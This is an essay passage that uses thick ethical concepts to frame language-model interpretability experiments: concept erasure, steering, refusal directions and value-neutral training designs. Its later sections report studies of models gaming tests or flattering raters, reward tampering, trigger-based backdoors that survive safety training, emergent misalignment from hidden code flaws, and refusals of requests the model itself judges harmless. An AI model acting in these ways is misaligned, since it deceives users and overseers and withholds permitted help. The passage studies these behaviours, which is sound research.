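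A more selective version of the experiment would erase only the model's verdicts on acts and keep its evaluations of outcomes, such as the boy's terror. Elstein and Hurka's analysis implies that the model should then succeed. But this is possible only if the model represents the two kinds of evaluation separately. An Inseparabilist could also reply that a model that still evaluates the boy's terror has some grasp of the point of "cruel".

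The model might also fail because the erasure stops it from using the word "cruel", which is strongly negative. To check this, experimenters could train a new classifier on the altered activations. If the classifier can pick out new cruel acts when the model can't, the model normally relies on evaluation, but a descriptive pattern is available too. That would also favour Descriptive Equivalence.

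Even a clear success would not resolve one of McDowell's doubts, because the model learned "cruel" while its evaluations were intact. McDowell doubts that an outsider could learn the concept without ever grasping its evaluative point.

### Erasing too much

If the sentences used to find the evaluative directions mention pain more often when describing bad acts than good ones, the directions will partly represent pain. Erasing them could then make the model fail because it has lost descriptive information about pain. The good acts should therefore include painful ones, such as a vet setting a broken leg, and the bad acts should include painless ones, such as fraud.

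The test itself has a related problem. Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) point out in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* that if a concept is statistically entangled with the other information in a representation, erasing it completely also erases some of that information. Suppose every cruel act in the test is bad and every merely harmful act is permissible. An eraser that removed every trace of which acts were bad would also remove every trace of which were cruel, so the model would fail the test whether Hare or McDowell was right.

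Experimenters can reduce this problem by fitting the eraser to a separate set of sentences in which pain and motive don't predict whether an act is bad. They can also include harmful acts that are bad but not cruel, such as when a drunk driver breaks a cyclist's leg.

### Erasing too little

The standard tool for erasing a concept is LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure. It changes the activations as little as possible while ensuring that no linear predictor of the concept has a lower average squared error than one that always gives the same answer. If μ is the average activation and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how the activations vary together, LEACE replaces x with

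x′ = x − Σ<sup>1/2</sup> P Σ<sup>−1/2</sup> (x − μ).

Multiplying by Σ<sup>−1/2</sup> rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction. P then picks out the part correlated with the concept. For a concept with two values, such as good and bad, that part has at most one direction, and removing it gives the two groups the same average activation.

Activations can still encode whether an act is good or bad when the two groups have equal averages. Suppose the activations for two bad acts are (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and those for two good acts are (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both groups average (0, 0), so LEACE doesn't change them. But multiplying the two numbers together gives 1 for each bad act and −1 for each good one. A nonlinear classifier could use this product to tell the groups apart, and so could the model's later layers.

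*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) distinguishes erasing a concept across a whole dataset from erasing it within each category of example. Bad acts might lie further along some direction than good acts in stories about punishment, but less far along it in stories about practical jokes. The averages for good and bad acts could then match across the dataset, but anyone who knew what a story was about could still use the direction to tell good acts from bad ones.

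Erasure can also be incomplete for new examples. Razdan and Balamurugan (2026), in *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain*, applied LEACE to seven traits, such as sycophancy and impoliteness, in three language models. They then trained new linear probes and tested them on held-out questions. The probes' average accuracy fell from 89.3% to 66.3% (chance was 50%). Removing a random direction left it at 89.3%, so LEACE had removed some information about the traits, but a good deal remained.

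Nonlinear methods remove more of the target concept than linear ones, but they often remove other information too. A common test uses about 400,000 online biographies, each labelled with the person's gender and one of 28 professions. The aim is to erase gender from a model's representations while keeping profession. Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025) used this test in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* to compare their method, LEOPARD, with two earlier ones on BERT representations.

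| Method | Accuracy in predicting gender | Accuracy in predicting profession |
|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 99.4% | 80.0% |
| FaRM | 58.8% | 55.6% |
| KRaM | 56.4% | 51.4% |
| LEOPARD, keeping 50 dimensions | 54.1% | 54.1% |
| LEOPARD, keeping 150 dimensions | 55.9% | 65.5% |
| Chance | 53.5% | 33.5% |

Simai and colleagues later erased gender from representations so that it could be predicted with about 56% accuracy, while profession could still be predicted with about 74% accuracy. They trained a network to rebuild each original representation from the erased version plus the person's gender, so the erased version had to retain everything else.

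How complete an erasure seems depends on how thoroughly researchers test for what remains. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) tried several nonlinear classifiers on each erased representation and reported the most successful. After erasure with the best of the earlier methods, which included FaRM and KRaM, these classifiers could still predict gender or race 8 to 14 percentage points better than chance.

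Akbari and colleagues' method erased gender almost completely, and on representations from a more capable model, DeepSeek, doing so only slightly reduced accuracy in predicting profession. They conclude that the loss of accuracy reflects what a particular model has learned, and not necessarily a real-world link between gender and profession. Similarly, if erasing evaluation left one model unable to apply "cruel" correctly, experimenters would need to test other models before drawing any conclusion about the concept.

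A model may also recover information that experimenters erase. *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* (2026) reports using LEACE to erase information about spatial extent at one point in a model. Within one attention sub-layer (a stage that combines information from different parts of the input), spatial extent was almost as easy to read as before. Experimenters should therefore erase evaluative content at every layer and keep checking whether it has returned.

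A test of separability should check whether removing the model's evaluative content damages its descriptive content, as well as whether the model has stopped calling acts bad. In *Hidden, Not Deleted*, Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026) trained small networks to compress 16 features into four numbers and then reconstruct them. In some networks, features A and B pointed in opposite directions along the same line. Removing B's direction raised the average error in reconstructing A from 0.020 to 0.046.

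Samanta and colleagues also trained networks to stop reporting B while holding their internal representations fixed. These networks ranked inputs containing B above inputs without it only 50.5% of the time, about chance. Restoring a single number in the output stage raised this to 81.5%. Similarly, a model that no longer called anything bad might still represent the evaluation internally.

Controls would help separate these possibilities. Experimenters could erase a random direction, or a non-evaluative one such as formality, and check that the model still recognises cruelty. After erasing the evaluation, they could also give the model another difficult task, such as telling games from other pastimes. If it failed at that too, the erasure probably did general damage. A new classifier needs its own control, because a powerful classifier can memorise almost anything. If it fits its training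 examples equally well when their labels are random, experimenters should trust only its results on new cases.

### Exchanging the evaluation

The second experiment uses pairs of words that are close in description but opposed in evaluation, such as "frugal" and "stingy" or "courageous" and "reckless". Experimenters would find an evaluative direction d, with a length of 1, from sentences that don't contain these words. If f and s are a model's average activations for "frugal" and "stingy", they could then replace f with

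f′ = f + (d · s − d · f)d.

This gives "frugal" the same projection onto d as "stingy" and leaves the rest of its activation unchanged. Suppose each activation has only two numbers and d is (0, 1). If "frugal" is (4, 3) and "stingy" is (4, −3), the exchange turns one exactly into the other. If "stingy" is (6, −3), the result is (4, −3), which still differs from "stingy" in the first number, which d doesn't capture.

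The more important question is how the altered model answers. Told that Ann is frugal, it should predict that she mends her old coat and still contributes to a colleague's leaving present. Told that she is stingy, it should predict that she avoids contributing. The exchange might have several results:

| Result | What it fits best |
|---|---|
| The model now predicts that Ann won't contribute | "Frugal" and "stingy" share a description, and the evaluation helps to settle whom each word fits |
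| The model makes the same predictions about Ann but disapproves of her | The description alone settles whom "frugal" fits, as Hare thought |
| "Courageous" becomes "reckless" only when experimenters also change how worthwhile the person's aim is | Elstein and Hurka's analysis |
| The model's answers make no sense | Inseparability, or an intervention that damaged the model |

The third result would be the most interesting, because the first experiment can't distinguish Elstein and Hurka's view from Inseparability. On their analysis, changing only the overall evaluation of a courageous act would produce a bad act that still had a worthwhile aim, which isn't recklessness. To get recklessness, experimenters would also have to change the evaluation of the aim, so that saving the drowning child counted for as little as winning the stuntman's bet.

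Even a perfect exchange would show how the model works, but it wouldn't settle how to analyse the concepts. A printer makes orange by combining yellow and magenta ink, but someone can understand "orange" without having the concept of magenta. An Inseparabilist could similarly accept that a model builds "stingy" out of reusable parts but still deny that the concept has those parts. A failed exchange wouldn't refute Separability either. We can define a bachelor as an unmarried man, but a model might represent "bachelor" without using its representations of "unmarried" and "man".

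The exchange also couldn't show whether the evaluation is part of a word's meaning, because experimenters could also reverse an association the model had learned only from how people use the word.

### What steering changes

Exchanging an evaluation is a form of steering, and steering often changes something other than what researchers intended. In *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (Gao, Peng and colleagues, 2026), four models judged whether behaviour was taboo, normal or expected in a given setting. The researchers made steering directions from questions in which A meant taboo, B normal and C expected. They then kept the directions but changed what the letters meant.

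When the answers were relabelled so that A meant expected, B taboo and C normal, steering still favoured the old letter. Preference for that letter rose by 3.00 on a log-probability scale, while preference for the intended meaning fell by 0.33. A component with 15.4% of the direction's squared length produced 96.3% of the effect on letters. On other questions, about whether actions were bad, okay or good, steering followed the meaning more than the letter. The problem doesn't always arise, but anyone who asks a model to choose between "frugal" and "stingy" should vary the labels.

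*Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (Yuan and Vlachos, 2026) describes a similar illusion in logic. Steering raised a small Llama model's accuracy at recognising contradictions, such as that between "Alice is married to Bob" and "Alice is married to Alice", from 0% to 100%, but only by making the model more likely to answer "contradiction". On other problems, the same steering reduced its accuracy from 99.6% to 40.4%.

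The equivalent check for thick concepts would be to apply the exchange where it should make no difference. If the model called Ann stingy even after reading that she gave half her wages to a neighbour, the exchange would only have made the model more likely to use negative words.

Strong steering can also damage a model's writing. Simai and colleagues steered a model away from toxic language and reduced its average toxicity score from 0.163 to 0.018. But its answers became less relevant to the prompts, and their perplexity, a measure of how improbable the text is under the unaltered model, rose from 3.44 to 6.86. A gentler setting reduced toxicity to 0.074 and raised perplexity only to 3.81. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 ways of controlling two models. Any method that altered activations and had a stronger effect than prompting also caused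 more side effects. Side effects generally grew with steering strength.

Experimenters can estimate in advance whether an exchange is likely to work. In *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026) divided the squared distance between the averages of positive and negative examples by the variation within the two groups. Across six models and 38 datasets, this ratio correlated at 0.76 with how well steering worked. If a model's good and bad examples overlap heavily, a failed exchange is poor evidence for Inseparability, because d may not represent the evaluation accurately.

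### Judging a request harmful and refusing it

These experiments mainly test how a model classifies acts and describes people. A model might classify perfectly and still not act on its evaluations. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, so refusals offer some evidence about how a model's evaluations relate to its actions.

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* that models represent whether a request is harmful along one direction and refusal along another. Steering along the harmfulness direction can make a model classify a harmless request as harmful. Steering along the refusal direction tends to make it refuse without reversing its classification. The paper also notes that, even without steering, a model may internally classify a request as harmless and still refuse it.

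The clarity of the separation varies by layer. *HARC* (2026) reports that the two directions are closely coupled in the middle layers and most distinct in the late ones, with a similar pattern in five model families.

The harmfulness direction distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones, which is good evidence that the model tracks harmfulness. It is weaker evidence that the model understands harmfulness, because the model could have learned which kinds of request its developers want it to refuse without representing what is bad about the harm. To test for understanding, researchers could describe an unfamiliar kind of harm to the model and ask it who would object and why.

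A model can refuse a request without being moved by harm. An officer might send a challenge to a duel only because his colonel ordered him to, although he doesn't think anyone has insulted him. A model that refuses a request it has judged harmless is a little like him. A model is moved by harm only if its judgement that something is harmful influences what it does, including when it isn't deciding whether to refuse.

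Suppose a model is planning an office party and usually rejects any game that would humiliate a shy guest. Experimenters could erase its evaluation of humiliation and have it choose again. If it started choosing such games but could still identify which ones would humiliate the guest, that would show that the evaluation had been influencing its choices and that the model could recognize humiliation without evaluating it.

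## Can a model be trained for capability without acquiring values?

Developers could try to prevent a model from acquiring values during training, instead of erasing its evaluations afterward. Value-neutral capability training is training meant to improve a system's predictions or problem-solving without giving it aims or changing those it has. Suppose a company wants a system that predicts how its staff will react to management decisions. It should predict that people will resent a manager who reads out Tom's mistakes at a meeting and laughs at them, but the company doesn't want it to side with either Tom or the manager. Developers could filter evaluative writing out of the training text, train a predictor that has no preferences about what happens, or keep the system's predictions and goals in separate modules.

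### Filtering the training text

If a filter deleted every sentence that contains a word like "cruel" or "wrong", the model could still learn a lot about values from the remaining text. "Nobody sat with the manager at lunch" contains no evaluative word, but in context it shows what the staff thought of him. Apologies, excuses and prison sentences are just as informative. A filter that caught all of these would have to remove most novels, court reports and newspapers.

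Such a filter would remove a model's ability to track and understand what people care about, along with any motivation to act on it. The filter makes sense only if a model can predict people without that understanding. If Hare is right, cruel acts share a descriptive pattern, but the filter would leave the model few examples to learn it from. If McDowell is right, the model would misclassify new forms of humiliation.

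A narrower filter would delete only text that might teach bad conduct, such as stories in which an AI system deceives its makers. The aim is to keep the model from acquiring bad motives while preserving its understanding. Motives and understanding are hard to separate in practice, because a model that had read nothing about fraudsters would be bad at judging whether an invoice was fraudulent. The filter would also have to recognise bad conduct, which is a value-laden category. Developers would have to start filtering early, since one small model had a shared direction for moral content within its first few thousand training steps.

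Adding evaluations may work better than removing them. Dung's *Values in science and AI alignment research* describes a 2023 experiment in which Tomasz Korbak and colleagues used human feedback during pretraining. People preferred the resulting model's answers to those of models that received feedback only after pretraining, and its task performance didn't decline. This is evidence that pretraining affects how a model later behaves, but it doesn't support filtering, because the model received more evaluative information than usual. Developers could similarly keep a cruel passage and label it as cruel, so that the model still learns how cruel people talk.

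### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues proposed a system called Scientist AI, which would explain and predict events without pursuing goals. They argue that modelling agents scientifically doesn't require being an agent. Yoshua Bengio founded the non-profit LawZero in 2025 to build the system. LawZero adopts the design principle that "understanding—even of arbitrary depth and scope—can be disentangled from preference". Scientist AI is therefore meant to track and understand thick concepts without being motivated by them, as Williams thought an observer could.

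In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) explain how they hope to train a capable model that doesn't acquire values. The training data would present measurements, computations and proofs as facts, and almost everything else as a record that somebody said something. "Torture is wrong" would become "Agent A said 'torture is wrong'", which is true or false whatever one thinks about moral truth. The system would then try to explain why people say what they say, instead of learning to imitate them. A person may make a claim because it is true, so the system must also estimate how likely that is. Bengio and colleagues specify what this conversion must achieve but don't yet provide an algorithm for it.

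Thick claims are awkward to convert. Suppose twelve people at the meeting separately write that the manager was cruel to Tom. One natural explanation is that he *was* cruel. If the condemnation in "cruel" comes only from how people use the word, this may be an ordinary factual hypothesis. On the Semantic View, however, the hypothesis is true only if the manager's behaviour was bad in some way, so the system can't assess it without evaluating that behaviour. Bengio and colleagues limit their guarantees of accuracy to claims that are determinately true or false, and don't promise that the system will converge on moral truth. The system could instead use the hypothesis that most people at the company would call the manager's behaviour cruel, which should be enough to predict what the staff will do.

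The system's probabilities also have to fit together. If X is an event and z ranges over the possible explanations, then

P(X) = Σ P(z) P(X | z).

Suppose the system assigns a 70% chance that the staff believe the manager meant to humiliate Tom, and a 30% chance that they believe he misjudged a joke. It gives an 80% chance of a petition in the first case and 10% in the second. The overall chance of a petition must be 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.59. *Latent Coherence* (2026) explains that a predictor that breaks this rule gives answers that depend on how someone divides up the question. The Scientist AI's training would penalise such inconsistencies. But a system could be perfectly consistent about the petition and still want one to happen, so it needs a further safeguard.

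That safeguard is *consequence invariance*. Training may reward the system for explaining its fixed data well, but never for what happens after people read its answers. Bengio and colleagues also give a formal definition, which they illustrate with a number z that goes up or down by 1 at each step. Published predictions affect it, so that saying a rise is likely makes a rise more likely, within limits. A predictor that wanted z to be 5 could predict a rise whenever z was below 5 and a fall whenever it was above. But the example treats up and down alike, so exchanging them should make no difference to a predictor with no preferences. If Q(up | z) is the probability it gives to a rise, then

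Q(up | z) = 1 − Q(up | −z).

The predictor with a preference for 5 breaks this rule because it predicts a rise at both 3 and −3. Bengio and colleagues point out that a predictor with a preference for z to be 0 would pass, because 0 is its own mirror image. They add that the protection depends on how many such exchanges someone can express in the system's language, but they don't analyse how many that is. Exchanging up and down is easy to define, but a mirror image of a future in which managers humiliate their staff is much harder to describe, so it is unclear how far this definition would rule out a preference about cruelty.

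Their main theorem limits the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor:

P(dangerous) ≤ C × R.

Suppose we group randomly initialised predictors by their score on the training objective. R is the largest fraction of dangerous predictors in any group, and C is the most by which training could multiply that fraction. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because serious harm would require many coordinated errors. In their example, a predictor checks a mental-health chatbot's messages, and to cause the harm it would have to wrongly approve 100 messages to each of 100 users. If 1% of predictors made any given error and the errors were independent, the fraction making all 10,000 would be 10<sup>−20,000</sup>.

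Bengio and colleagues say that the 1% is only illustrative and that the theorem doesn't assume independence. Independence matters, though, because a predictor whose concept of harm left out emotional dependence might approve all 10,000 messages for the same reason. A single mistake about a thick concept can therefore look like a coordinated plan, and might be far more common than the calculation suggests.

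The designers also have to define harm. Bengio and colleagues leave this decision to humans, and say that a definition that held up under optimisation would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself. The predictor would assess risk under several interpretations of the definition, to err on the side of caution. It would therefore need an accurate model of harm, even though it would not have the goal of preventing it. A separate program would block answers whose predicted risk was too high.

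LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) stresses that the argument doesn't cover deliberate misuse, isolated honest mistakes or larger agents built on top of the predictor. The 2025 proposal describes how someone could build such an agent, with a goal supplied by the user, by repeatedly asking the predictor how to achieve that goal and telling it what happened after each action.

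If Williams is right about observers, Scientist AI need not be worse at predicting people. But people often predict others by imagining how they would feel themselves, and a system without feelings or preferences would need some other method. Nobody yet knows how well such a method would work at scale. In July, LawZero (2026) announced that the chip-maker Nvidia had donated computing resources to train and test its core components. In September, *ALL IN 2026* (Fortin, 2026) reported that Canada and Germany would give LawZero up to 300 million dollars. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027.

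### A separate cost module

Yann LeCun (2022), then chief AI scientist at Meta, proposed an agent that has goals but keeps them separate from its model of the world. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* describes a design with six modules. A perception module estimates the current state of the world, and a world model predicts future states. A cost module computes what LeCun's slides call "discomfort", and an actor looks for the sequence of actions that would minimize it. The remaining two are a short-term memory and a configurator, which adjusts the other modules for the task at hand.

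Suppose a robot built this way is choosing a game for an office party. Its world model predicts that charades will leave a shy guest red-faced and silent, while a quiz will leave everyone talking. If its cost module assigns a discomfort of 8 to the first outcome and 2 to the second, the robot chooses the quiz. If a designer reversed the two numbers, the robot would make the same predictions but choose the game that humiliates the guest. The proposal therefore keeps all three relations to a thick concept and confines one of them, being moved by it, to a single module.

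The cost module can't penalise humiliation unless some part of the robot can recognise it. If the world model predicts only faces and sounds, the cost module has to distinguish faces that are red from humiliation from those that are red from dancing. If the world model already marks humiliation, it has learned a thick concept, though it may represent only what people would call humiliating. Both arrangements are possible if an agent can understand a concept without being motivated by it. But a designer who wanted a world model with no grasp of values would have to choose the first, which would make the robot worse at predicting what the guests did next.

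Modules drawn as separate boxes in a diagram can also affect each other's learning. Meta AI explains that each module can pass information about how to reduce an objective back to the modules that feed into it. If designers used the cost module's output to train the world model, the world model might learn to represent guests' embarrassment in detail and ignore their boredom. Replacing the cost module later wouldn't supply the missing detail. Designers could avoid this by training the world model only on prediction.

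LeCun left Meta in late 2025 and now works on world models at a new company, AMI Labs, which has $1.03 billion according to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026). *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that LeCun considers large language models a dead end. *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (ClawBeat, 2026), summarising a TechCrunch report, quotes an AMI vice-president as saying in September that the company was in a "research and building phase". LeCun's 2022 slides emphasise learning by predicting parts of the input, such as future frames of a video. A world model trained only on video would be closer to McDowell's outsider than a language model is, because its training data would show a guest going red but include no written complaint about it.

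| Proposal | What it tries to remove | What it might lose in predicting people |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering out all evaluative text | Tracking, understanding and being moved | Most of what people resent, admire or forgive |
| Filtering out examples of bad conduct | Being moved by bad motives | The ability to anticipate wrongdoers |
| Scientist AI | Being moved by anything | Perhaps nothing, if it doesn't need feelings of its own |
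| Separate cost module | Nothing, but it confines being moved to one module | Depends on what the world model learns from |

### When technical training changes conduct

It can be hard to foresee which training will affect a model's values, though people who want value-neutral training usually assume they can tell. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answered requests for code with programs that contained security flaws it didn't mention. Afterwards the model sometimes gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, such as saying that AI should enslave humans. It did so about 20% of the time on a small set of selected questions, while the original model almost never did. Betley and colleagues called this *emergent misalignment*.

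In the same study, the flawed code alone wasn't enough to cause the effect. In another set of examples, the assistant wrote the same kind of code, but the user had asked for insecure programs for a computer security class. A model fine-tuned on these examples didn't start giving malicious answers. The difference was that the assistant was being treacherous when it hid flaws from the user, and helpful when it supplied them for a class.

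Thick concepts therefore seem to describe the difference well, but they may not explain the effect. One explanation is that the model learned a persona. Its training text included many characters who sabotage other people's work, along with other things such characters say, so training it to sabotage users may have made it more likely to respond like one of them. Later in 2025, OpenAI researchers found support for this in GPT-4o's activations. A feature that was most active on text from morally questionable characters strongly influenced the misalignment. Strengthening it produced malicious answers, and weakening it reduced them. Fine-tuning the misaligned model on a few hundred harmless examples largely restored its earlier behaviour.

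Shared representations could also produce the effect, with or without a persona. If a model's directions for treachery and cruelty overlap, training that pushes it along one will also push it along the other, as steering does. Both explanations could hold even if description and evaluation are separable.

Experimenters could test whether thick concepts affect how a model generalises. They could fine-tune three copies of a model on advice that people rate as equally bad, using cowardly advice for one copy, stingy advice for another and cruel advice for the third. If all three became malicious in the same general way, a thin representation of badness would be enough to explain why the bad behaviour spread beyond the training examples. But if the copy trained on cowardly advice recommended cowardice in many new situations and remained as kind and generous as before, it would be generalising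 according to a thick concept.

Technical training doesn't always change a model's conduct. Dung quotes a 2022 study by Bai, Jones and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, who combined training for helpfulness and harmlessness with training in skills such as coding and summarisation. They reported no loss in alignment or performance. This fits the comparison by Betley and colleagues, since an ordinary coding exercise doesn't involve betraying anyone. Bai, Jones and colleagues also found that alignment training improved the capabilities of large models, so it may be hard to classify a training method as affecting only capability or only values.

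A model may also behave badly only in special circumstances. Dung describes a 2024 experiment in which Hubinger and colleagues trained models to misbehave only when a prompt contained a certain trigger. Standard safety training sometimes failed to remove this behaviour. A model that seems unchanged after technical training may therefore have changed in ways the tests didn't reveal.

Reward can teach a model new aims even if none of its training examples show bad conduct. In a 2025 proposal, Bengio and colleagues argue that training on human ratings rewards a model for its effects on the people who rate it. Flattery is one way to get a good rating. They also mention that a leading AI developer had seen a model try and fail to tamper with its own reward. Suppose developers reward a model for code that passes automatic tests. The model might learn to write good code, or it might learn to do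 whatever makes the tests pass. If it then looked for ways to satisfy the grader in every task, it would have acquired an aim from purely technical training.

Reward incentives can explain this without appealing to thick concepts, since an automatic test doesn't assess honesty or loyalty. Thick concepts become useful to the model when a person does the grading. A model that can predict which answers a rater will find rude or condescending can get better ratings. It would track these concepts, but its behavior would be driven by approval rather than by what is bad about rudeness. This is a fact about what current training methods tend to produce, so it counts little against the strong orthogonality thesis.

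### Harmful and honest as training targets

Most developers want their models to have some values. They ask people to compare a model's answers by how "helpful, harmless, and honest" they are, train a second model to predict these judgements, and reward the first model for answers that the second one scores highly. Dung calls claims about the results *mixed claims*, meaning empirical claims that presuppose a value judgement. For example, whether this training makes a model more helpful may depend on whether a quick answer that users like is more helpful than a longer one that teaches them more.

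Researchers could avoid making the value judgement by stating their results conditionally, for example "*if* being helpful means giving answers that raters prefer, then this method makes models more helpful." Dung replies that they rarely do this, and that in the empirical studies Dung discusses, no abstract presents the conclusions as depending on ethical assumptions. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reviews 94 papers on aligning AI with human values. Most of them didn't define values and relied heavily on preferences instead.

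"Honest" may seem easier to define without a value judgement. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) defines an honest answer as the one the system itself considers most probable. A truthful answer is a correct one. Suppose a system believes that an invoice is genuine but calls it a forgery because its trainer expects that answer. If the invoice is forged, the answer is truthful but dishonest. Rewarding correct answers might therefore teach a system to say what its trainers believe, even when it believes something else.

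This definition leaves out a lot of what people value in honesty. An estate agent might answer every question accurately but change the subject whenever a buyer approaches the damp wall. Each answer is honest by the definition, but most people wouldn't call the agent honest. Bengio and colleagues use "honest" to mean "calibrated, fair, and non-strategic", which would exclude the agent, but it also seems to exclude a doctor who waits until a patient's daughter has arrived before giving a bad diagnosis. Developers can reasonably use a technical definition, as long as nobody assumes a system that meets it is honest in the ordinary sense.

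A preference rating is a thin proxy for someone's values, because it records which of two answers they thought better but not why. Ratings are easy to collect and cover almost any subject, but people can prefer something for reasons that have little to do with what they value. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, give the example of compulsive scrolling. A system that learns from choices can't distinguish someone who scrolls compulsively from someone who loves what they are reading.

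*Aligning AI with Human Values*, a workshop draft by Chang (2025), proposes giving machines information about values directly. One of its examples is an American health-care algorithm that was meant to find the sickest patients but predicted how much their care would cost. It missed more than half of the Black patients who should have qualified, because they tended to receive less care than equally ill white patients. Chang argues that no non-evaluative proxy can stand in for a value across a wide range of circumstances. This resembles the claim that evaluative concepts are shapeless, and a defender of Descriptive Equivalence would reject both claims for the same reasons.

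A practical objection to Chang's proposal is that it still relies on a proxy, because information about values has to reach the machine in some form. If nurses mark each patient's need on a scale from 1 to 10, the machine receives a number that stands in for need, just as cost did. The nurses may also share the prejudices that distorted the costs. Their marks could still be a much better proxy than cost, because nurses who understand need can respond to features of a case that nobody thought to list.

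Edelman and colleagues propose "thick models of value", a name that draws on both philosophers' thick concepts and Geertz's thick description. These models would record why people hold a value and how it relates to their other values. A list of preferences can show that a woman ranks honesty above comfort, but not that she values honesty because it makes trust possible. A written instruction such as "be honest" leaves the system to work out what honesty involves. A system that represented the link between honesty and trust could identify what was wrong with the estate agent's behaviour, even though every answer was accurate.

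Such a model must distinguish values from addictions, passing fashions and the effects of manipulation. Edelman and colleagues want to do this without deciding which values people should have. But "addiction" and "manipulation" are thick terms, and people disagree about where they apply. Someone who spends twelve hours a day practising a video game may call it dedication, while their parents call it compulsion. Edelman and colleagues suggest asking whether people would, on reflection, endorse a change in their values. This may help the player and the parents understand each other, but they could still disagree after careful reflection.

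Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that their approach is "still mostly theoretical" and has few implementations. Even a complete thick model of honesty would mainly help a system track and understand the concept. Developers would still have to train the system to act on it. If they rewarded the system based on how honest its answers seemed to a rater, it could learn to seek the rater's approval instead.
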